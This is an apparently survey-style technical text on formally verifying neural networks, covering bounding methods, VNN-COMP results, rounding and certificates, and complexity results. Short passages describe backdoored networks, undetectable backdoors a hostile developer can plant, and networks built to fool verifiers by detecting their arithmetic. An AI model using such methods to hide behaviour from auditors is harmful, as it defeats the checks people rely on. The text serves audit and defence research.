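Branch and bound tightens a loose bound by splitting the problem into cases. We first split on whether the first unit is active, meaning that its input is at least 0. If it is inactive, then h1 = 0 and y = h2, which is at most 2. If it is active, then h1 = x1 + x2, but relaxing the second unit still gives a bound of 3, so we also split on whether the second unit is active. If it is, y = 2x1, and if it isn't, y = x1 + x2. Both are at most 2, which proves the claim.

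This took three of four possible cases. A network with n units can have up to 2^n cases, and verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a complete tool depends on settling most cases early. β-CROWN builds the choices about which units are active into the bound calculation, which lets a GPU work on thousands of cases at once.

A tool can also cut the input region into smaller boxes, which works well for controllers with only a few inputs. In the example, however, this can prove that y is at most 2.001 but never that it is at most 2. The box in the corner where x1 = x2 = 1, however small, contains inputs on both sides of the line x1 = x2, where the second unit switches on. If the box has sides of length d, the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 2 + d/2.

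Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search for a counterexample by combining logic with arithmetic. Each unit is either active, with output equal to its input, or inactive, with output 0, and the solver must pick one case for each unit. Suppose it searches for an input with y > 2 and first tries making unit 1 inactive. Then y = h2 ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2, so it records that unit 1 must be active. By the same reasoning, unit 2 must be active. With both units active, y = 2x1 ≤ 2, so no counterexample exists. NeuralSAT, a tool in the annual competition, records contradictory combinations this way and never tries them again.

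Mixed-integer programming gives each unit a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For the first unit, the constraints are h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h1 ≤ 2a and h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2(1 − a). They force h1 to equal x1 + x2 when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0. A solver that maximises y under these constraints gets exactly 2. If we let a take any value between 0 and 1, adding the last two constraints gives h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, which is the upper side of the triangle. Solvers start from this easier problem and then branch on a.

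| Method | Upper bound on y | Sound | Complete for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 4 | Yes | No |
| Triangle relaxation | 3 | Yes | No |
| Branch and bound on the units | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| SMT solving | Shows that y > 2 is impossible | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2 | Yes | Yes |

"Complete" here assumes unlimited time, and both columns assume that the tool has no bugs and calculates exactly.

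### The annual competition

Since 2020, developers have compared their tools at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for correctly deciding whether the property holds, loses 150 points for a wrong answer, and scores 0 for no answer.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 instances in the regular track and gave no wrong answers.

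*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 regular instances in 24 sets. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 instances, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 instances solved. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code.

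Many instances were easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without any splitting, solved 46%.

The winner's 2026 results show that difficulty varies greatly between sets. The table gives the average time limit where the limit differs between instances.

| Problem set | Weights per network | Time limit | Instances | Solved |
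|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 100% |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 100% |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 80% |
| Image classifiers trained to be easier to certify | Not stated | 6 min | 60 | 63% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 62% |

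The ACAS Xu networks advise pilots which way to turn, and each has only five inputs and 300 units. When researchers first verified them in 2017, some instances took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the limit of about two minutes per instance.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of the largest network, VGG-16, but only 123 of 200 properties of transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow changes to only a single pixel, so few units can switch. The transformer properties allow changes to every pixel, and attention involves products and exponentials, which are harder to enclose than ReLU. The organisers had also removed the transformer instances that a simple method could prove.

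Extra time often does not help. For the classifiers trained to be easier to certify, the proposer of the set first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties for up to 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 still timed out. For one of the wider networks, 14% of the properties timed out.

### What the tools certified

Most of these properties concern robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular input do not change the label, so a proof for one photograph does not apply to another. Some sets go beyond robustness and test whether an aircraft part's predicted remaining life stays within a range, whether a power grid model respects physical limits, or whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. One set requires safety certificates for controllers to hold over the whole range of states.

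The sentence classifiers come closest to language models. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier checks a small network on a box containing the lists for several rewordings of the sentence. The winning verifier proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662. These results don't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a counterexample may be a point in the box that corresponds to no sentence.

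### Wrong answers

In 2026, eight of the 13 tools had answers marked incorrect: α,β-CROWN and CORA had 1 each, SobolBox 2, ACT 10, SuperSimple 14, nnenum 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. These counts include answers of "violated" without a valid counterexample, and Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that wrote its counterexamples.

These figures may understate the number of false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they mark a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, 77 more than the winner did. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the set's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

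Two sets address this problem directly. One consists of networks translated from 100 logical formulas whose answers were already known. The other contains networks with hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. The winner's only incorrect answer came from the second set, as did eight of NeuralSAT's.

SobolBox shows why soundness matters. It samples inputs, searches from the most promising ones for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025 the organisers marked 55 of its answers as incorrect under their stricter rule for accepting counterexamples, and 437 when they allowed a small numerical tolerance.

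### Spreading the work over several processors

The bound calculations must fit in a GPU's memory. To relieve this limit, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for training large models on many GPUs. They tested the techniques on only two GPUs.

One technique divides both the weights and the calculation between GPUs. The largest network tested had a layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs, or about 1.07 billion weights. Dividing it cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. The test measured only memory use, and no certified property is reported for the network. The technique also replaces some linear relaxations with intervals, whose errors grow from layer to layer. On a six-layer network, the bounds differed by more than 700 from those computed on a single GPU. They were still sound, but probably too loose to prove anything useful.

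The other technique divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when needed. It produces the same bounds as one GPU and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to certify one property of a CIFAR-100 image classifier, but a single GPU certified the same property with slightly less memory.

The experiments also showed that other data often takes up more memory than the weights. During branch and bound on a small digit classifier, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the adjustable slopes about 1.5 gigabytes, because each case needs its own slopes. Spreading verification over many GPUs will therefore require dividing the slopes among them as well as the weights.

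### Proofs about texts of every length

The competition tools work only on networks with a fixed number of inputs. For transformers that accept text of any length, satisfiability is undecidable in general, but a proof about a particular system may still exist. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, found such proofs for programs in C-RASP, a small language designed to express what transformers can compute.

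A C-RASP program counts how many positions up to the current one meet a condition, then compares the counts. For instance, to check whether square brackets match, it counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts the text if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end.

Jiang and colleagues translate each program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which every variable is an endless stream of values. A count becomes a running total, which depends only on the previous total and the current symbol. Kind 2, an existing verification tool, can then try to prove by induction that a claim holds at every step, and so for texts of every length. If the claim is false, Kind 2 can return a text as a counterexample, but some attempts may never finish.

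An automated search produced the programs, starting with 1,000 labelled examples of up to 100 symbols. For matching brackets, the first program it found was right on 99.5% of the test examples. Jiang and colleagues then compared candidate programs with a correct reference program and added each counterexample to the examples for the next search. After 21 rounds and about 70 seconds, they had a program that provably accepts exactly the same texts as the reference.

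This worked for 15 of 18 languages within a 300-second limit. In a second task, the program had to fit the examples and provably accept only texts allowed by a partial specification. Of the 18 attempts, 11 succeeded.

None of these programs came from a trained transformer. To transfer a certificate to a real network, someone would have to prove that the network computes the same function as the program. Jiang and colleagues know of no work that extracts C-RASP programs from trained networks.

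### Using an explanation of the network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which algorithm a network's weights implement. A correct explanation might also shorten a proof of the network's performance. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

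There are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, so a computer can try them all. The network mostly attends to the largest number and copies it, so a shorter proof can bound how strongly the other numbers could interfere instead of running every list. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds.

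The main obstacle was "structureless errors." An explanation describes the weights only approximately, and the proof must assume the worst case for each remaining error. These worst cases add up, even if the actual errors mostly cancel. The guarantees also covered only average accuracy, so they would not rule out a rare but harmful output.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied verification to parts of a real language model, the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 (2019). It extends findings about a single input to a small region around that input. In the second of the model's twelve layers, a method based on zonotopes certified 47.9% of 480 claims about attention for input changes of up to 0.001, while CROWN certified 0.2%. These claims concern an intermediate step of the calculation, so they put no limit on what GPT-2 writes.

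### The distance to frontier language models

The largest open language models have around a trillion weights, about 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks at all.

The region of inputs is a bigger obstacle than the number of weights. To check whether a language model ever prints a signing key in response to a prompt of at most 1,000 tokens, a verifier could enclose the numerical codes of all 50,000 tokens in one box at each position. But most points in those boxes would correspond to no token, and the bounds would almost certainly be too wide to exclude the key. Splitting the boxes until each contains a single token would amount to testing prompts one at a time.

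Replies of many tokens add a further difficulty, because a bound must cover every possible continuation, either individually or through a set that contains them all. None of the results above certifies a property of a frontier model's replies to arbitrary prompts. They cover small networks, small regions or individual steps, and the properties they certify may not be the ones an auditor wants.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

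Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. In the example network, rounding can invalidate a correct proof. Suppose x1 = 1 and x2 = 5/8192, and the computer stores h1 and h2 in the standard 16-bit format. The format has no number between 1 and about 1.00098, so x1 + x2, about 1.00061, rounds up to 1.00098. Below 1 the spacing is finer, and x1 − x2 rounds to about 0.99951.

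If the computer adds these two values with 32 bits, y is about 2.00049, so the claim that y is at most 2 is false. If it also rounds the sum to 16 bits, with the same weights and input, y is exactly 2 and the claim holds.

The competition's organisers met this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. Accepting near misses would have created a different problem, because one tool could prove a property while another reported a near miss as a counterexample, and both would count as correct. For 2026 the organisers therefore specified which software version judges counterexamples and required the input to lie exactly within the region. An output that misses the violation threshold by at most 0.0001 still earns points, but it cannot invalidate another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since borderline cases still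 depend on details of how the software runs the network.

A verifier can allow for its own rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say their tool is sound in this respect when it runs on an ordinary processor. But bounds that contain the real-number output may still exclude the output that the deployed network produces. *No Soundness in the Real World*, whose definitions of "sound" and "complete" appeared earlier, demonstrated this by fooling every verifier it tested with networks built to detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly.

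To rule this out, the auditor must specify the arithmetic of the deployed system, including the order in which it adds numbers, or prove a bound that covers every order it might use. A safety margin also helps. In the example, a proof that y is at most 2 shows that the rounded output stays below 2.01, provided the auditor also proves that the total rounding error is less than 0.01.

### Certificates for a separate checker

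A verifier may have to check thousands of cases to conclude that no counterexample exists, and it may be a large program with bugs. If it also produces a certificate that a much simpler program can check, as in proof-carrying code, auditors don't have to trust the verifier.

For the example network, a certificate could list the three cases and the inequalities that settle each one:

- Unit 1 inactive: y = h2, and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Adding half of x1 ≤ 1 and half of −x2 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
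- Both units active: y = 2x1, and doubling x1 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- Only unit 1 active: y = x1 + x2, and adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, that each formula follows from the weights, and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier no longer matters. It needs no method for choosing good splits or slopes. But a certificate grows with the number of cases, so a proof that took millions of splits may take a lot of space to store and a long time to check. The certificate also depends on the verifier's model of the network. If that model uses real numbers, checking the certificate does not establish what the network does when its arithmetic is rounded.

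Several research groups have built verifiers that produce such proofs, but the competition does not yet require them. Its organisers describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal.

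## How much exact verification must cost in the worst case

Verifying ReLU networks is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT, so no complete verifier can run in polynomial time on every network unless P equals NP. On many networks, though, complete verifiers avoid most of the 2^n cases that n units can produce.

### A network that encodes a formula

Here is a small 3-SAT formula with three clauses, all of which an assignment of true and false to a, b and c must satisfy:

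(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) and (a or not b or not c)

To turn it into a network, we use one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a. For the clause "a or b or c", one unit computes ReLU(1 − a − b − c). If all three inputs are 0, the clause fails and the unit outputs a penalty of 1. If at least one input is 1, it outputs 0. The same method gives ReLU(a + b − c − 1) for the second clause and ReLU(b + c − a − 1) for the third.

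Fractional inputs cause a problem because every clause unit outputs 0 when a, b and c are all ½, although ½ means neither true nor false. So the network adds a penalty of x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. This equals x up to ½ and 1 − x above it, so it is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. When all three inputs are ½, the penalties add up to 1.5.

The output y is the sum of all the penalties. It is 0 exactly when the inputs encode an assignment that satisfies the formula, such as a = 1 and b = c = 0.

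If a formula has three different variables in each clause and no assignment satisfies it, y is at least 1 whatever the inputs. Rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that fails some clause, so all three of that clause's terms round to 0. If those terms sum to s before rounding, the fraction penalties for the three variables also sum to s. The clause's own penalty is at least 1 − s, so the four penalties total at least 1.

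The claim "y is always at least ½" is therefore true if and only if the formula has no satisfying assignment. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network needs only m + 2n units in one hidden layer. A procedure that quickly decided such claims for every ReLU network could be used to quickly decide 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP.

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published the first proof of this kind in 2017. It appeared in the paper that introduced Reluplex, the SMT solver they built for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. In 2021 Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the result holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

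### Short evidence for violations only

Deciding whether a violation exists is also in NP, because every violation has short evidence. The usual proof takes as evidence a list of which units are active, rather than the violating input itself, because an input made of real numbers might need infinitely many digits. Once the list is fixed, every value in the network is a linear function of the inputs, so the input region, the conditions for each unit to be active or inactive, and the violation itself can all be written as linear inequalities. Linear programming can then determine in polynomial time whether any input satisfies them all.

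In the example, we might guess that ReLU(2a − 1) is active and that ReLU(2b − 1), ReLU(2c − 1) and the three clause units are inactive. Then y = 1 − a + b + c, and a linear program finds its minimum, 0, at a = 1 and b = c = 0. Wurm (2026) observes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that papers on verification have repeatedly proved this result, although it is a special case of a theorem about linear arithmetic that Eduardo Sontag published in 1985.

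Finding a violation is therefore NP-complete, and showing that there is none is coNP-complete, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) states. Many papers call both problems "verification" and describe them as NP-complete. An unsafe network always has a short certificate that it is unsafe. If every safe network had a short certificate that it is safe, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers think unlikely. A better proof format can shorten many safety certificates, but it probably cannot keep all of them short.

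### Fewer layers and fewer inputs

The 3-SAT network has one hidden layer and one output, but the proof confines its inputs to the range from 0 to 1. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) showed that the problem stays hard for every input region that contains a small ball. In a network without constant terms, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If such a network has a positive output for any input, it also has one for inputs arbitrarily close to zero, so shrinking the region does not make the search easier.

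Reducing the number of inputs lowers the worst-case amount of computation. In a network with one hidden layer, the boundary between where a unit is active and inactive is a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and so on. With n units and d inputs, these boundaries divide the input space into at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n. The network is linear on each region, so solving one linear program per region and output condition is enough for exact verification. For 300 units and five inputs, there are at most about 20 billion regions, compared with about 10^90 combinations of active and inactive units.

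Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, used this method to verify such networks in time polynomial in the number of units, for any fixed number of inputs. This is consistent with the hardness of 3-SAT, since the 3-SAT network has one input per variable. They proved a similar result for "two-level lattice" networks, which compute some linear functions, take the smallest value in each of several groups, and output the largest of those. Any ReLU network can be rewritten in this form, but the result may be exponentially larger, in which case verifying it instead saves no time.

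Depth can make verification hard even with very few inputs. According to *Additive Models Explained* (2025), the problem is NP-hard for networks with a single input and a single output. Each layer of such a network can compute the function 2x − ReLU(4x − 2), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying this function n times gives 2^(n−1) peaks, which lets a deep network treat one number as a long list of true and false values.

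Even with one hidden layer and only five inputs, the bound is 20 billion regions, and each further input multiplies it by roughly the number of units. Ideally, the running time would be some function of the number of inputs, d, multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. Computer scientists call a problem solvable in such time fixed-parameter tractable.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives strong evidence that no algorithm can verify a network in time that is a fixed power of the network's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of inputs. The proof uses the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph of n points contains k points that are all linked to one another. Trying every group of k points takes about n^k steps, and nobody knows an algorithm that confines k to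 a separate factor in this way. The paper translates the clique problem into verifying a network with one hidden layer and a number of inputs proportional to k, so such an algorithm for verification would give one for cliques. This makes verification W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs. Each further hidden layer raises the difficulty by at least one level in the hierarchy of classes W[1], W[2] and so on. The paper also shows that deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another is W[1]-hard.

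A closely related question, whether a layer is injective, is much easier. A layer is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, which matters for recovering the input from the output. Deciding this for one ReLU layer is coNP-complete, but the 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues gives an algorithm that explores at most about (d + 1)^d branches, where d is the number of inputs. For five inputs that is 7,776 branches, however many units the layer has. The later paper shows that this advantage probably disappears once the network has a second hidden layer.

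### Noise in the weights

Networks that are hard to verify might depend on exact coincidences between weights, and then a little random noise would make them easy to verify. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming is slow on specially constructed problems but fast on average after small random changes to them. Smoothed analysis measures an algorithm's running time on a problem chosen by an adversary, averaged over random changes to that problem.

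Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, studied networks whose weights lie between −1 and 1, with random noise of standard deviation 2^−11 (about 0.0005) added to every weight and constant. If a sound and complete verifier ran in polynomial time on average for every such network, fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP with only a small chance of error. Most researchers doubt that such algorithms exist, so this noise is unlikely to make exact verification easy in general.

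The 3-SAT network described above would not be enough to prove this, because its lowest output is 0 for a satisfiable formula and at least 1 for an unsatisfiable one, and in a large network the noise from thousands of units could easily exceed that difference. Soltanalian therefore uses formulas that are either satisfiable or so far from it that every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. Johan Håstad had proved that telling these two kinds apart is still NP-hard. The difference in output then grows in proportion to the number of clauses m and outgrows the effect of the noise. The noise changes the correct verdict with probability at most e^(−m/8), which is about 0.03% for 64 clauses.

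Simulations illustrate why the large difference is needed. Soltanalian measured how much noise a network could tolerate before the guarantee failed half the time. When the difference grew with the network, this noise level stayed at about 0.0011 as the network became 128 times larger. When a single clause accounted for the whole difference, the noise level fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085.

### Weights that the auditor does not know exactly

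After random noise changes a network, the auditor can check the specific weights that result. But on an analogue chip, or in memory that radiation or an attacker can corrupt, each weight may have any value within some range, so a proof must cover every combination of values.

A network without ReLUs is a linear function when its weights are known, so linear programming can verify it quickly. But if the weights are unknown, the network multiplies unknown numbers. For example, a signal of 1 that passes through a weight p and then a weight q comes out as p × q, so requiring an output of 1 forces q to be 1/p. Wurm combined such conditions with sums to show that verification with unknown weights is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The problems equivalent to this one form a class called the existential theory of the reals,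 which contains NP and lies within PSPACE, so verification is still decidable.

The result holds even if the ranges shrink as the network grows, in proportion to any fixed power of 1 over the number of weights, so better manufacturing does not remove the difficulty. However, the proof needs some weights to appear in two places, as they do in the convolutional layers of image classifiers. Wurm leaves open what happens if every weight appears only once, or if only one weight is faulty. Tools based on mixed-integer programming cannot cover faulty weights just by treating the weights as additional unknowns, because their constraints would no longer be linear.

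### Secrets and backdoors

Wurm also classified some properties that auditors care about more than robustness, including confidentiality, which no procedure can decide for programs in general. For a ReLU network, we can make a second copy that shares the public inputs but has its own secret ones, and check whether the two outputs ever differ. Verifying confidentiality this way is coNP-complete, like ordinary verification. Wurm adds that exact confidentiality is too strict a requirement for trained networks, which will probably fail it by a tiny amount if the secret correlates with anything in the training data.

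Detecting backdoors is harder. In the usual case, someone tampers with the training data so that a small patch of pixels, the trigger, forces the network to give a particular label whatever the rest of the picture shows. An auditor must search through possible triggers and, for each one, establish how the network labels every picture that carries it. If the trigger's pixels can take only a finite set of values, this problem is complete for the complexity class Σ2P, one level above NP. Wurm concludes that no scanner that makes only polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier can always be right, unless the hierarchy of classes above NP collapses, which most researchers do not expect.

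Many practical scanners simplify the search by letting the trigger's pixels take any value, including fractions. Wurm gives an example in which this produces a false alarm. The network has no trigger if pixels must be 0 or 1. But a pixel value of ½ makes a variable and its negation both count as false, and the network then always gives the target label. This may be one reason scanners report triggers that nobody planted.

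### Rounded numbers

Verifying rounded networks is also NP-hard, even though rounding makes the set of inputs finite. This is because the 3-SAT network needs only small whole-number weights, so fixed-point arithmetic with enough bits to hold the sums computes its output exactly.

Wurm cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification in fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic is PSPACE-complete if the specification can be a formula about strings of bits. When an auditor can quickly run the network on a given input and check the result against the specification, finding a violation remains in NP, as it does for the signing key. The higher class matters only when the specification or number format prevents such a quick check.

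### Smooth functions over the real numbers

Some networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, e^x/(e^x + 1), instead of ReLU. If we treat their values as exact real numbers, nobody knows whether verification is decidable.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that this question is equivalent to one that Alfred Tarski raised around 1950. Tarski had shown that the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication is decidable, and he asked whether it remains decidable when the exponential function is added. The equivalence holds for networks that can use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a unit that computes a logarithm. Logarithms turn products into sums, so these networks can express equations that involve multiplication as well as exponentials. A positive answer to Tarski's question would also mean that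 verification is decidable for networks that use only some of these functions.

The difficulty comes from exact ties. Suppose the claim is that the output is at most 2. If some input gives more than 2, a search with increasing precision will find it. If every input in a closed, bounded region gives an output below 2, increasingly tight bounds will prove that. But if the highest output is exactly 2, more digits can only show that it is very close to 2, so a decision procedure needs some way to recognise equality.

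Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that such a procedure exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture is, roughly, that exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations except those that follow from rules such as e^(x+y) = e^x × e^y. They also showed that a weaker form of the conjecture is equivalent to a positive answer to Tarski's question. In *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026), Berarducci and Gallinaro found a simple set of axioms that proves or refutes every statement of this kind, but they too had to assume Schanuel's conjecture. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026) calls the conjecture "widely open".

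Adding the sine function as well makes the theory undecidable, because sine is zero at regular intervals and formulas can use these zeros to pick out the whole numbers.

An auditor can avoid Tarski's problem by accepting a small error. If the verifier may give either answer when the output is within some margin of the limit, exact ties no longer matter. Isac and colleagues note that, with such a tolerance, finding a network's highest output is NP-complete for smooth functions as well as for ReLU. Tarski's problem also does not affect deployed networks, because their rounded inputs are finite in number.

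### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-hardness shows that exact verification probably needs more than polynomial time, but not how much more. For sharper estimates, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. OpenAI's proof of October 2026 refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) then gave another algorithm, found by an internal Claude model. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments.

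Some published bounds on verification relied on the hypothesis, while others rest on different assumptions:

| Bound | Assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm verifies every ReLU network | P ≠ NP | Unaffected; P versus NP is still open |
| Noise in the weights does not make verification easy (Soltanalian) | Fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP | Unaffected |
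| The number of inputs affects more than a separate factor (Froese and colleagues, 2026) | The clique problem is not fixed-parameter tractable | Still open, but the hypothesis would have implied the assumption |
| For a fixed number of layers, checking every region is close to the fastest method (Froese and colleagues, 2026) | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Assumption false |
| Injectivity of a layer with m units and d inputs needs time exponential in m + d (Froese and colleagues, 2024) | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Assumption false |

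The last two bounds are no longer supported, but they may still be true. Computational Complexity makes this point about the hypothesis's consequences in general. Someone might prove the bounds another way, or find an algorithm that beats them. The translations behind them remain valid. For example, a much faster way to verify networks with few inputs would still give a much faster way to find cliques, but the hypothesis is no longer a reason to think this is impossible.

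The new algorithms do not obviously speed up verification. OpenAI's algorithm works for formulas whose clauses have a fixed maximum length, not for NP problems in general. According to the same blog post, it does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a verification problem would similarly require variables for the bits of the arithmetic as well as for the units. Even for 3-SAT networks, the algorithm would make no practical difference, since Szeider calculates that its fastest version improves on exhaustive search only for formulas with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses.

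### Whether Rice's theorem has a finite counterpart

Rice's theorem applies to every non-trivial property of the function a program computes, whereas the NP-hardness results concern particular properties. They do not show whether every non-trivial property of a finite network is hard to decide.

Computer scientists have studied this for Boolean circuits, which are built from a finite number of AND, OR and NOT gates. ReLU networks can imitate these circuits on inputs of 0 and 1, because ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b" and 1 − a computes "not a". Rice's theorem has no exact counterpart for circuits, because some non-trivial properties of the function a circuit computes are easy to decide. For example, an auditor can run a circuit once to check whether it outputs 1 when every input is 0.

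Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan proved a narrower counterpart in *Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Circuit Complexity Theory* (2000). It covers properties that depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1, such as "at least one", "exactly 17" or "an even number". Every non-trivial property of this kind is at least as hard to decide as any problem in UP, the class of NP problems in which each "yes" has exactly one piece of evidence. Factoring can be stated as a UP problem, so a fast way to decide any one of these properties for all circuits would also factor large numbers quickly. If an output of 1 means that a model breaks a rule, the result applies to non-trivial questions about how many inputs lead to a breach.

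Rice's theorem suggests that, for programs in general, a procedure that must always be right can get no more information about a program's behaviour from reading its code than from running it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proposed a finite counterpart while studying how to disguise programs. They conjectured that if a fast algorithm can decide a property of a function from a circuit that computes it, then a fast algorithm can decide the same property just by running the circuit on inputs of its choice. This conjecture is now known as the Black-Box Hypothesis.

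Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and colleagues examined the conjecture in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (2017). If it is true, P does not equal NP. If P did equal NP, a fast algorithm could read any circuit and determine whether some input makes it output 1. Someone who could only run the circuit might need about 2^n attempts to find a single such input among 2^n, so reading would help and the conjecture would be false. They also showed that certain kinds of counterexample to the conjecture would lead to surprisingly fast algorithms for circuit satisfiability. Proving that reading helps by finding such a counterexample may therefore be as hard as finding a fast algorithm for satisfiability.

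Auditors can still gain from access to the weights, because the conjecture concerns algorithms that must be right about every circuit. By reading the weights of a particular network, an auditor may immediately settle a question that no feasible number of runs could. For example, if every weight leading to the output is 0, the output is the same for all inputs. Verification tools also rely on the weights to compute all their bounds.

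### What the worst case does not show about trained networks

The 3-SAT network is hard to verify because somebody chose its weights to encode a hard formula. Trained weights are chosen for a different purpose, and none of these theorems shows that trained networks are usually hard to verify. Soltanalian says that the theorem about noise does not predict how long a verifier will take on trained networks. The theorem also does not rule out fast methods for networks that have few inputs or a special architecture, or for those where training leaves a wide margin between the outputs and the limit.

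How long exact verification takes often depends more on the number of undecided units than on the total number of units. A unit is undecided if quick bounds can't show that it stays active or stays inactive throughout the input region. With 20 undecided units, at most 2^20 cases remain, or about a million linear programs, whether the network has 300 units or 300,000. Developers can train networks to have few undecided units, although this may make the networks less accurate.

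No theorem shows that trained networks are usually easy to verify, and a hostile developer can make one hard to verify on purpose. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues showed how a developer could plant a backdoor in certain kinds of network so that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network. A developer can produce such networks at will, so hard cases need not be rare. An auditor who suspects this can refuse any network that comes without a checkable proof of the required property.

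## The view that Löb's theorem limits what a reasoning system can trust

In the audits described so far, a person or program outside the AI system does the checking. Some researchers think the harder case is a system that must do the checking itself, because it is about to rewrite its own code or build a successor. They work in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, and many have worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Traditional models treat a rational agent as separate from its surroundings. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties that arise when the agent is part of the world it reasons about and so has to reason about itself.

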